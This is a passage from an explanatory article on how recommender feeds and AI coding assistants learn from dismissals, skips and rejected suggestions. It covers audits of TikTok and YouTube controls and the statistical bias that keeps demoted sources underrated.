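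The live effects were small and mostly in the expected direction. On the homepage, repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. The number of people who dismissed anything fell by 2.05%, compared with a 0.14% fall in the number of viewers, even though the model hadn't trained on dismissals. In the full-screen feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.10%. Viewing that another model classed as unsatisfying fell by 0.35%, while satisfying viewing stayed the same.

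In a separate experiment on the full-screen feed, the researchers added skips to the training loss and saw more general benefits. A measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, the diversity of recommendations by 0.88%, and the number of people active for at least an hour a day by 0.61%. Repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%.

Responsiveness was over 60% in the simulation, but dislikes fell by only 2.44% on the live platform. The results differ because the simulation tested the retrieval model alone, immediately after a dislike. On the live platform, dislikes are rare, so most recommendations don't follow one, and the ranking stage was already removing some of what people had disliked. The study is good evidence that training on dislikes makes a retrieval model react to them, but it doesn't show how long the reaction lasts or how much of it a user would notice.

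### Models that learn from a history of rejections

Later methods give rejections a larger role in the model. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) divides each person's interactions into a positive and a negative history and trains a separate network on each. Part of the loss pushes the patterns in the two histories apart, so the model learns what distinguishes a run of likes from a run of dislikes. Cheng and colleagues at Tencent, whose results appear earlier, instead mixed recent skips into a single history.

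*CoNRec* trains a language model to predict which items a person will reject, rather than which they will like. The next item a person rejects depends heavily on the order in which the recommender showed items, so *CoNRec* judges its predictions against rejections over several later days and gives some credit for items similar to the rejected ones.

The negative terms in a weighted sum depend on good predictions of dislikes. With better predictions, the same weight of −55.72 could affect the ranking much more, because the predicted chances would differ more between posts. The influence of dismissals could therefore double over a year even if the published weight stayed the same.

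### When showing nothing is better

A feed normally fills the screen, so even a post with a very low score can appear if the alternatives score even lower. An assistant doesn't have to show anything, so its designers need a rule for how likely a user must be to accept a suggestion before it is worth showing.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has explained how it sets that rule. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains it on acceptances and rejections, using a simplified version of the rewards:

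- +0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if she rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is better than showing nothing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. If an acceptance earns a reward of *a* and a rejection a penalty of *b*, the threshold is *b* / (*a* + *b*). If Cursor had made the penalty equal to the reward, the threshold would be 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

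A simpler design leaves the model unchanged and filters its suggestions. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, computed a score from 11 pieces of information, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They preferred to change the model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

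Cursor trained its model with policy gradient methods, in which the model acts with some randomness and training makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh reactions. Each round took one and a half to two hours in September 2025.

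The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers were doing the same amount of coding, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected. That is a very good result for a rule based only on acceptance.

A system's designers have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open project modelled on Cursor's method, which records a rejection if the programmer makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab to accept a suggestion within 10 seconds. The project therefore records a rejection even if the programmer is still checking whether the suggestion is correct when the 10 seconds run out.

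### How one dismissal spreads

Removing only the dismissed item would do little, because the person was unlikely to see it again anyway, so the recommender's response has to extend to other items. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* tells users that after they select "Not Interested" on a post, the system will try to filter out similar content. The effect of a dismissal therefore depends largely on which content the system treats as similar.

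Suppose a model describes each item with a list of two numbers, the first for how much it concerns blood pressure and the second for how much it concerns cooking. The reader's own list is (1, 1). She dismisses an article on blood pressure whose list is (0.9, 0.1), and the system subtracts half of that list from hers, as Rocchio's algorithm would with γ set to 0.5. Her list is now (0.55, 0.95).

| Item | Its list | Match before | Match after |
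|---|---|---|---|
| The dismissed article | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Another article on blood pressure | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| A recipe | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The second article falls almost as far as the one she dismissed. The retrieval formula used to give it the same probability as the recipe, but now gives it about three-quarters of the recipe's probability, since exp(0.63 − 0.91) is roughly 0.76. The drop is the same whether the article came from source A or source B, and whether or not it was correct, because neither of the two numbers representing it depends on its source or accuracy. Real models represent each item with a far longer list of numbers, which can reflect who published it. Training makes these numbers reflect whatever helps to predict behaviour, which may not include accuracy.

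Some systems also demote the source by a fixed rule. The code that Twitter published in 2023 did so, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. After one "not interested", it multiplied the scores of all posts by the same author by 0.2 for that user. The penalty then faded in a straight line over 140 days:

multiplier = 0.2 + 0.8 × (days since the dismissal / 140)

After 70 days the author's posts were back to 60% of their normal scores, but the user didn't necessarily see 60% as many of them. Narayanan gives the same warning about Twitter's boost for paying subscribers, which multiplied their scores by two to four. Their reach could have grown by less or more than that, depending on the user and on what else was competing for a place in her feed.

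If source A were an account under this rule and the reader had used that button, any one of her 40 dismissals would have cut its scores by 80%. Only two of the 40 dismissed items were wrong. If her complaint was that she already knew the news, the rule lowers A's scores because it was one of several sources to report it. Demoting similar items makes a different mistake by lowering every source's articles on blood pressure, though it leaves A's articles on other subjects alone. Neither method is better in general, and a system can't choose the right one without information about why she dismissed the item.

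A dismissal can also affect people who have never dismissed anything. In a model like Google's, each person has her own list, but everyone shares the same list for a given item. When training lowers the match between a reader and an item she dismissed, it changes both the item's list and the network that computes hers. This also lowers the item's match with people who have similar histories. One dismissal among millions has a negligible effect on others, but many dismissals from similar people add up.

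Recommenders also use other people's behaviour to make sensible guesses for someone new, so engineers can't simply remove its influence. They can keep some effects personal, as Twitter did with its author penalty, while the model's predictions continue to draw on everybody's behaviour. The participant in Li and colleagues' study who avoided "Not interested" for the sake of other readers was broadly right that her feedback could affect them. She probably overestimated the effect of her own tap, though a coordinated group could have a larger one.

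### A cap on unwanted items

None of these methods guarantees a limit on how many unwanted items a user will see. A weight of −55.72, for example, makes unwanted posts rarer, but nobody can tell from the number how many will still get through. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) instead sets a limit on the share of unwanted items and derives the filter needed to meet it.

The method is called conformal risk control. The recommender first predicts how likely the person is to reject each item, then drops every item above some threshold. To choose the threshold, engineers take n past lists of recommendations for which they know what people rejected. They try different thresholds on these lists and compute R, the average share of unwanted items that would have remained. They then pick the most permissive threshold that satisfies:

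(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the limit. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which everything on the next list is unwanted. With a limit of 1% and 999 past lists, R can be at most about 0.9%. With only 99 lists, the added 1 alone reaches the limit, so R has to be zero.

The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but the threshold then has to be stricter, and the filter drops more items that people would have liked. It depends on the next list resembling the past ones, so it can fail if people's tastes change suddenly. It is also an average, so a recommender could meet a 1% limit overall while a few users got far more than 1%.

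Strict filtering can leave too few items to fill a screen. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* fills the gaps with items the person has already watched, on the reasoning that her past behaviour shows they are safe. In its tests on data from the video service, this limited unwanted videos without shortening the lists. However, viewers may not welcome so many repeats, and past data can't show whether they would.

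The limit applies to what people reject, whatever their reason. Suppose a system could predict the chances of dismissal in the earlier breakdown of source A's 100 items and had to keep dismissals to 20% of what it showed. It would first drop the 25 unwelcome items, which the reader dismisses 88% of the time, and then the 12 she already knew about, which she dismisses 50% of the time. She would dismiss 12 of the remaining 63, or 19%, which meets the limit. All 37 dropped items were correct. The five wrong ones would remain, and their share of what she sees from A would rise from 5% to about 8%.

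## How far feeds obey a dismissal, and for how long

The weights and training methods behind a feed give only a rough idea of what a person will see after she dismisses something. Responsiveness measures this more directly. In terms of the share of her feed that similar items take up, it is:

responsiveness = 1 − (share with the feedback / share without it)

A responsiveness of 0 means the feedback changed nothing, and 1 means similar items disappeared. Persistence is how long the reduction lasts after the user stops giving the feedback. A feed could remove a topic completely and bring it back the next day, or reduce it by a tenth permanently.

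It is hard to find out what the share would have been without the feedback. Suppose that 20% of a person's feed is about cooking, she presses "Not interested" on several cooking videos, and a week later the share is 12%. Responsiveness is zero if the share would have fallen to 12% anyway, but 50% if it would have risen to 24%. The platform's log is consistent with both cases because it contains only the feed she got.

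The larger Kuaishou log used in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* has the same gap. The average user in it watched 7,417 videos, and about 29% of users gave negative feedback on at least one. Comparing those users with the rest wouldn't fill the gap, because people who reject a topic have probably been shown a lot of it.

Feeds also change for reasons users can't see. In early 2026, after an investor group took over TikTok's US business, users noticed that political videos were getting few views and suspected censorship. Eight academics compared those videos with posts on topics such as recipes and the Oscars. Views of all of them had collapsed at the same time, after a data centre outage, according to KIOS's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

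Measuring responsiveness therefore requires a comparison group that differs only in the feedback it gives. Google's researchers created one in a simulation, as the previous section described. Outsiders have used bots with identical histories and volunteers assigned to groups at random.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (May 2026), a Northeastern University study, used bots to run TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones. It covered three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. ChatGPT classified each video as on or off topic from its description, hashtags and similar text. Its labels matched human raters' about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos.

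In each run, the bot first gave an account an interest in one topic. It searched for the topic, watched the first 25 results, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. By then the topic made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts trained on cooking or betting, and 38% for those trained on fitness. The feed of a new account that skipped everything was 8.5% cooking, 1.5% fitness and 1.5% betting.

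The researchers then cloned the account by recording the messages the app had sent to TikTok about those 200 videos, altering them so they seemed to come from a new account, and sending them again. When they checked four clones, the next 200 videos contained about as much cooking as the original account's, and far more than three new accounts got. They could therefore treat the clones differently and attribute any large difference in their feeds to the treatment.

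They tried this first on cooking, with two clones for each treatment and 200 videos per clone:

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% | |
| Skipped them | 16% | 47.5% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% | 84.4% |

The last two clones got statistically no more cooking videos than an account with no history. The figure for skipping combines two changes, because those clones started skipping cooking videos and also stopped watching them, and either change could account for most of the drop.

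The main experiment had fifteen runs, five for each topic, with 200 videos in each phase. In the second phase, two clones skipped videos on the topic and two watched them and then marked them "Not interested". The clones that used the button received significantly fewer topic videos than those that skipped in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs. The other five runs showed no significant difference. No clone kept watching topic videos without marking them, so these runs only compare the two signals with each other. Only the cooking test in the table measures responsiveness directly.

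### What the relapses were

In the third phase, one of the two skipping clones and one of the two "Not interested" clones went back to watching every video on the topic. The others continued as before. The researchers counted a relapse when the clone that had gone back got significantly more topic videos than its partner:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
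| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Some press reports leave out that these accounts had started watching the topic again. Origo's *A TikTok egyik legfontosabb gombja nem is működik mindig?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the rejected content quickly returned after the test accounts stopped using the button. The university's own article, Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, opens with a warning that topics may return "within minutes" and mentions the renewed watching only further down.

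The relapses show that new viewing can outweigh 200 videos' worth of earlier rejection. The experiment didn't test whether a dismissal on TikTok stops working as soon as the user stops repeating it, although both openings imply that it does. Testing this would require a clone that stopped rejecting the topic and then treated it like any other, and the third phase included no such clone.

The experiment also can't show how much the earlier rejections slowed the topic's return, because every clone had rejected videos before it began watching them again. Relapses were less common after "Not interested" (5 of 15 runs) than after skipping (11 of 15), which may mean that TikTok gives the button a longer-lasting effect. But an account that gets almost no betting videos has few chances to watch one, which could also explain the difference. The researchers kept the phases to 200 videos partly because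 more rejection might have left no topic videos for the third phase. This shortage of videos to watch matters even more for a demoted source, which the next section discusses.

The test for a relapse was also strict. If the clone that kept rejecting got 10 topic videos out of 200, its partner would have needed about 25 to count as a relapse, so the researchers would have recorded no relapse even if the partner got twice as many topic videos.

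Whether a feed is wrong to bring back a dismissed topic depends on why the person is watching it again. Someone who was tired of recipes in March may want them in June, and a feed that still hid them would serve her badly. Someone trying to give up betting may watch a betting video in a weak moment and need the feed to keep obeying the old dismissal. TikTok gets the same signal from both. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as labeled is a "dark pattern" (a deceptive design) and breaks the European Union's Digital Services Act. That argument is stronger for the second person than for the first. TikTok had not replied to the university's request for comment when the article appeared.

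TikTok also has a stronger control, Algo Refresh, which it promotes as a way to reset recommendations. New York's attorney general alleges that the reset lasts for only 200 videos, after which TikTok uses the person's older history again. If so, the reset has very low persistence by design. The complaint, which a court unsealed in October 2026, also alleges that TikTok ran three experiments in 2023 in which users got a version of the control that did nothing. The experiments covered more than 63,000 placements, according to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*. TikTok disputes the state's description of Algo Refresh and says that it routinely tests features.

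If the allegation is true, TikTok has had the comparison group that outsiders lack. According to the complaint, TikTok used the group to measure time spent in the app and advertising revenue.

### Mozilla's volunteers on YouTube

Four years before the TikTok audit, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran an experiment on YouTube with a similar placebo, but told its volunteers about it. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reported the results for 22,722 people who had installed a browser extension. Mozilla randomly assigned each person to one of six groups, and in five of them the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested" or a "Don't recommend channel", removed the video from the person's watch history, or, as the placebo, did nothing. The sixth group didn't get the button.

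The people whose button did nothing also pressed it on videos they didn't want, so their later recommendations show what YouTube suggests to people who reject a video when the rejection doesn't reach YouTube.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, only 6,147 of the volunteers rejected any videos between December 2021 and June 2022. They rejected 30,314, or about five each. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected one.

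"Similar" needed a definition, and two videos about different games can look alike to everyone except a gamer. Mozilla wrote a policy with several kinds of similarity, including the same subject, the same political or social opinions, and the same type of undesirable content. Twenty-four research assistants from Exeter University applied it to 44,434 pairs. Mozilla then used their labels to train a model that compared titles, descriptions, transcripts and channels. The model judged about 93% of pairs correctly, as Mozilla reported when releasing it, but that was not accurate enough to detect small differences between the groups. Mozilla therefore compared the groups on the pairs that people had labelled. Tubefilter (2022) gives the rates:

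| What the button sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among labelled pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |

The 39% is a share of labelled pairs, though Tubefilter describes it as the share of participants who got bad recommendations. It is also inflated, because Mozilla had picked most of those pairs to cover the whole range from very different to very similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* gives a model-based estimate of about 2.3% across all the pairs from the group whose button did nothing. If the same reductions apply to that rate, 23 bad recommendations in every 1,000 would fall to about 20 after "Not interested" and 13 after "Don't recommend channel".

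The experiment also gives some of the best available evidence on how long the effect of a rejection lasts. Mozilla compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks, and later than that. The controls had a small but lasting effect, which didn't change significantly across these periods. Bad recommendations became rarer over time in general, perhaps because what was popular on YouTube changed or because YouTube gradually gives old interests less weight. A volunteer who watched only her own feed could easily have credited that decline to the button.

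Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the volunteers may not be typical YouTube users because they had chosen to install an extension for reporting regrettable videos. Tubefilter also points out that Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, so Mozilla could benefit from criticising YouTube, which Google owns.

### A defence of breadth or of weak controls?

YouTube objected to the study's premise. Its spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, told the New York Times that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" and that doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. By Mezha.Media's account of her reply, "Not interested" is meant to remove one particular video, and "Don't recommend channel" one channel. If so, an 11% fall in similar videos is more than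 "Not interested" is meant to achieve.

This is a good defence for a single dismissal, since the reader with high blood pressure may have dismissed an article only because she already knew the news.

The defence is weaker when someone keeps rejecting similar videos. Mozilla's examples of bad recommendations include horror clips and war footage, and a person who has rejected several gruesome videos isn't at risk of an echo chamber if YouTube stops suggesting them. Avoiding echo chambers also doesn't explain why "Don't recommend channel" failed to block channels completely. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations when the button did nothing and still about 0.1% when it sent the request to block the channel, even within the first week. Some people may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

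An experiment from the month before YouTube's reply also fits badly with it. The University of Michigan researchers whose survey of YouTube users appeared earlier also ran 139 bots in August 2022, as they report in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each bot watched 40 videos on one of four topics and then made 40 attempts to get rid of the topic. The bots that used "Not interested" pressed it whenever the homepage offered a video from a channel on the researchers' list for that topic:

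| Topic | Share of homepage before | Share of homepage after |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 18% | 0% |
| Antitheism | 42% | 2% |
| Political left | 28% | 10% |
| Political right | 26% | 2% |

The average reduction was 88%. Each percentage in the table comes from only 50 recommendations, but the pattern is clear. Bots that only refreshed the page ended with an average of 34%, compared with 3.5% for those that used the button, so responsiveness was about 90%.

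YouTube's homepage therefore came close to filtering out whole viewpoints for an account that repeatedly asked it to. The system could evidently do much more than remove one video, and the weak results for Mozilla's volunteers did not come from a firm rule about keeping recommendations varied. In the list of recommendations beside a video, however, none of the bots' methods significantly reduced the number of videos on the topic.

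A platform can also protect breadth and still let people turn a subject down. TikTok's Manage Topics, launched in June 2025, has sliders for more than ten categories, such as dance and sports. TikTok says they tailor the range of content without removing any of it entirely, according to Social Media Today's *TikTok Adds Option to Limit AI Content in Your For You Feed*. In 2022, by contrast, YouTube's help page offered "several ways to influence these recommendations", as Fortune (2022) quotes it, so a viewer could reasonably have expected more than the removal of one video. YouTube's reply fairly explains why one press should have a limited effect, but it doesn't justify leaving viewers without a clear way to ask for a stronger one.

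### Why the audits disagree

"Not interested" cut similar videos by 84% in an audit of TikTok and by 11% in Mozilla's audit of YouTube. The Michigan experiment helps to explain the gap because it was also run on YouTube but used the same method as the TikTok audit.

| | *When 'For You' Isn't For You* | Ricks and McCrosky | *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* |
|---|---|---|---|
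| Platform | TikTok | YouTube | YouTube |
| Published | 2026 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Accounts | Bots | Volunteers | Bots |
| Rejections | Every topic video the bot identified among 200 | About five per person who rejected any | Up to 40 |
| What counts as similar | Same broad topic | Too similar to one rejected video | From a channel on the topic |
| Reduction after "Not interested" | 84% | 11% | 88% (homepage) |

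The differences between TikTok and YouTube, and between the feeds of 2022 and 2026, can't be the main reason the results vary, because the two YouTube experiments took place within months of each other and produced 11% and 88%.

The number of rejections probably matters a lot. A bot presses the button every time, whereas people rarely do, especially when it is hard to reach. On TikTok, "Not interested" requires a long press or opening the Share menu. Mozilla's one-click button roughly doubled the feedback people gave, from 23 to 50 pieces per 1,000 videos watched, excluding the heaviest users.

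A volunteer might also reject one horror video and watch two others that evening, and the relapses on TikTok show how strongly renewed watching can affect recommendations. Mozilla acknowledged that what people did after a rejection might justify recommending similar videos. The Michigan researchers added that volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. If people in the group whose Mozilla button did nothing used YouTube's buttons, that group got fewer bad recommendations than it otherwise would have, and Mozilla's estimates are too low.

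The definition of "similar" may affect which control appears most effective. For the Michigan bots, "Don't recommend channel" reduced the topic by only 49%, because videos on the same topic from other channels still appeared. Mozilla's comparison favours that control, since two videos from one horror channel are very likely to count as similar. This can't be the whole explanation, because the control was also the most effective in Mozilla's data when the two videos came from different channels.

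The bots show how well a feed can respond when someone rejects a topic every time it appears. Mozilla's results are closer to what ordinary users get, at least for YouTube in 2022.

### How long an audit stays valid

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier audits, about three and a half years after the older one. The work took them roughly nine person-months. One team's published code was missing essential parts, and the link to the other team's code didn't work. TikTok banned five of their bots towards the end of the audit and another 15 after it.

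The earlier audits had found that following an account shaped the feed most and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its recommender, but they also found that some earlier bots had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others.

The choice of measurement could also make the effect of location look enormous or modest. The researchers compared the feeds of bots in different countries by their hashtags. When they used the proportion of hashtags that two videos shared, feeds from different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

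European privacy law requires TikTok to give users their data on request. The bots' data included their viewing but lacked most of their likes and follows. Data from ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website had the same gap. An auditor working through the website could therefore conclude that TikTok ignores a button when in fact the press never reached the recommender.

Mosnar and colleagues didn't test negative feedback, so their study doesn't contradict the Northeastern results. The Northeastern team also avoided the website problem by using the mobile app. The relapse counts are still less reliable than the cooking test's 84%, because they come from five runs per topic and a different significance threshold could change several of them. The bots also had no other interests, whereas a person who rejects fitness videos usually finds something else to watch, which may push the unwanted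 topic out of the feed faster.

TikTok's new American owners may also change how its US feed works. Repeating the experiment every few months would show whether the counts still hold, but cloning depends on undocumented parts of the app that TikTok can change at any time.

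## Why a demoted source rarely recovers

When Mozilla's volunteers asked YouTube to stop recommending a channel, YouTube still recommended it about a quarter as often as it otherwise would have. A channel in that position can regain its place only if the viewer reacts well to its videos, and she now sees very few of them. One dismissal can start a loop:

1. A person dismisses an item.
2. The recommender lowers the rank of the item's source.
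3. The source gets fewer exposures.
4. The recommender collects fewer reactions to the source.
5. With little new evidence, the rank stays low.

The loop spares the person items she doesn't want if the first judgement was right, but a wrong judgement can last because the recommender has stopped collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Overrating a source tends to be corrected sooner, because the recommender shows the source often and the dismissals that follow lower its rank.

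Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as information restriction* (2001), after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They argued that learning from success biases people and organisations against risky and unfamiliar options.

### How large the error is

Suppose a source's true value to a reader is 0 on some scale. Each item she sees gives the recommender one noisy measurement of that value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The recommender shows her one item. If the measurement is positive, the recommender shows her a second item and averages the two measurements. If the first measurement is negative, the recommender never shows her the source again and keeps that measurement as its estimate of the source's value.

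The first result is positive half of the time, and positive results average 0.80 (the square root of 2/π). The second result averages 0, because that is the true value, so the average of the two is 0.40. The other half of the time the first result is negative. Those results average −0.80, and nothing pulls them back towards zero. Overall, the average estimate is:

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (−0.80) = −0.20

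Every measurement was fair, and the recommender did nothing but take averages. The error comes entirely from the rule for when to measure again.

Few recommenders are as strict as this one. However, Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a bad start only leads to fewer observations. If the number of further observations rises with the first average, the final average will be too low in expectation, whatever the distribution of the results. For normal results and a cut-off at the true value of 0, the size of the error is:

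average error = −σ√k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results and k is the number of items in the first round. The recommender shows h more items after a positive start and l more after a negative one. With k = 1, h = 1 and l = 0, the formula gives the −0.20 above. The next table starts with two items and adds ten more if their average is positive:

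| Further items after a negative start | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.235 |
| 1 | −0.141 |
| 5 | −0.034 |
| 10 | 0 |

The error in the second row arises because later items dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two items average +1, the source gets ten more, and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, it gets only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. Designers can avoid most of this error by still giving a demoted source half as many further exposures, as in the third row.

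The error is proportional to σ, so it is larger for a source whose items vary a lot. It disappears as observations accumulate, which takes a long time for a source that people rarely see.

A recommender could give less weight to small samples, so Denrell also considered a Bayesian learner, which starts from a sensible prior belief and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Its beliefs are correct on average across many sources because the high ones are more extreme, but most are still too low. In a simulation that added ten items after a good start and one after a bad start, 53.4% of the final beliefs were below the average value of all sources, and this rose to 57.7% when results were noisier. A slightly underrated source can therefore still be left out if the feed only has room for those above the average.

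According to Denrell, laboratory experiments on risk-taking and field data on company executives support the hot stove effect in people. He didn't test a recommender, but he applies the effect to online reviews, where customers avoid badly reviewed products and so leave few new reviews to correct the bad ones.

### Source A on trial

The reader with high blood pressure accepts 60% of the items from source A and 90% of those from source B. Suppose that the recommender tries each source with three items and drops it if she accepts fewer than two. The chance that it drops A is the chance that she accepts none plus the chance that she accepts exactly one:

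0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%

For B it is:

0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.001 + 0.027 = 2.8%

The recommender would be right to conclude that she accepts B's items more often than A's. But if the rule is meant to keep every source whose items she accepts at least half the time, it should keep both, and it wrongly drops A more than a third of the time. In those cases, A's recorded acceptance rate averages 27%, less than half the true rate, and the recommender collects no further data that could correct it.

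A's accuracy doesn't affect the result. In the earlier breakdown, she dismissed the same share of A's correct items as of its wrong ones, so A fails 35.2% of the time even when its first three items are all correct.

A longer trial makes the recommender less likely to drop A, but the risk falls slowly. If the recommender shows nine items and requires five acceptances, it still drops A 26.7% of the time. With 99 items and a requirement of 50, it drops A about 2% of the time, but by then she has dismissed about 40 of A's items. In the same trial of a source whose items she accepts only 10% of the time, she would dismiss about 89.

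If A is popular with readers like her, the model may also raise its predictions for A in her feed. An assistant that learns from a single user has no data from other readers to draw on.

### Which way the bias runs

A real feed compares many sources over many rounds. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the average result for each source is still too low in expectation, provided that the rule for choosing sources meets two conditions:

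- *Exploit:* if the rule would choose a source with a given average, it would also choose that source with a higher average, other things being equal.
- *Independence of irrelevant options:* when the rule doesn't choose a source, that source's results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

Many standard methods meet both conditions. A feed may break the second, because dismissing A's article on blood pressure can also lower similar articles from other sources. With only two sources, the proof doesn't need the second.

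Their simplest example can be applied to the two health sources. The recommender shows one item from each, then a third item from whichever did better, choosing A if there is a tie. On average, it estimates A's acceptance rate at 49.2% instead of the true 60%, and B's at 88.2% instead of 90%. If ties go to B instead, the averages are 58.8% and 87.3%. A's average error is then small because A gets the third item only 6% of the time, so its exposure hardly depends on how it did. But almost every estimate of A then rests on a single item, so it is either 0% or 100%.

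The bias can also last. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a recommender that always chose the option with the best average so far stopped trying the losing options after the first few rounds. After 1,000 rounds, its estimates were still about 0.2 too low, when individual results had a standard deviation of 1.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, objected that this result could mislead people who use such data. The result applies when both the option and the time to examine it are chosen in advance, but people often stop collecting data when the results look good and then report the option that looks best. Both habits push the estimate upwards. For example, if the recommender stopped testing source A as soon as the reader accepted one item, its average estimate of A's acceptance rate would be 76.6%. Shin and colleagues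 also proved that for one well-known method, lil'UCB, the upward bias always outweighs the downward bias, so the average for the option it finally reports is biased upwards.

Their objection is correct, but it doesn't help a demoted source. It implies that the source at the top of a ranking may be overrated. By the same reasoning, a source at the bottom may be underrated, since a low average put it there. The averages of the lowest-ranked sources will tend to be too low, even if every source had the same number of exposures.

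In August 2026 Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the size of the bias for a family of methods called upper confidence bound, or UCB. These methods add a bonus to each source's average, which shrinks as the source gets more exposures. In the standard version, UCB1, the score of a source with n exposures after t rounds is:

score = average + √(2 × ln t / n)

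Their formulas become exact only as the number of rounds grows, but they give a rough idea of the effect on source A. Out of 1,000 items from the two sources, about 78 would come from A, and its estimated acceptance rate would be about 1.5 percentage points too low on average. The random error from having only 78 observations is 5.5 points, so for a clearly less popular source, lack of data is a bigger problem than the bias.

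When there is a single best source, its bias is negligible, but when two sources tie for the best, the bias can be about as large as the random error. Going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces it by only about 29% relative to that error. If the reader liked A and B equally, the recommender could therefore underrate either of them for a very long time.

Wang, Chen and Lu exclude methods that explore too little, including those that always choose the source with the best average so far. Such a method can permanently stop choosing the best source. A recommender that doesn't deliberately explore is more like these methods than like UCB1.

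### When taste itself changes

So far, the reader's taste has stayed the same and only the recommender's estimate has been wrong. But dismissing A's items may also make her like A less. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies this possibility with a model in which a person's interest in an item is a number, μ, and she clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). Her interest can change each time she sees the item, for example by rising when she clicks and falling when she doesn't.

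They call interest degenerate if it moves without limit from where it started. If the recommender keeps showing the same item forever, the conditions for this are mild:

- *Weak degeneracy* means that interest reaches values arbitrarily far from the start, though it may come back. It happens if there is some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. (There is also a technical requirement of continuity.)
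- *Strong degeneracy* means that interest moves away and stays away. It also requires steps of limited size and, at extreme levels, an average push further outwards that never falls below some fixed amount.

The conditions are mathematically mild, but they assume that interest reinforces itself, which isn't always true. The Pandora listeners had praised some songs but skipped them because they played too often. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) extended the model to allow for random noise and for people losing interest. Noise slowed the loop but didn't stop it. However, if an item's appeal occasionally reset, even with a small probability, interest could no longer grow without limit. The proof covers items that people liked at the start, so it doesn't establish how far dislike can go.

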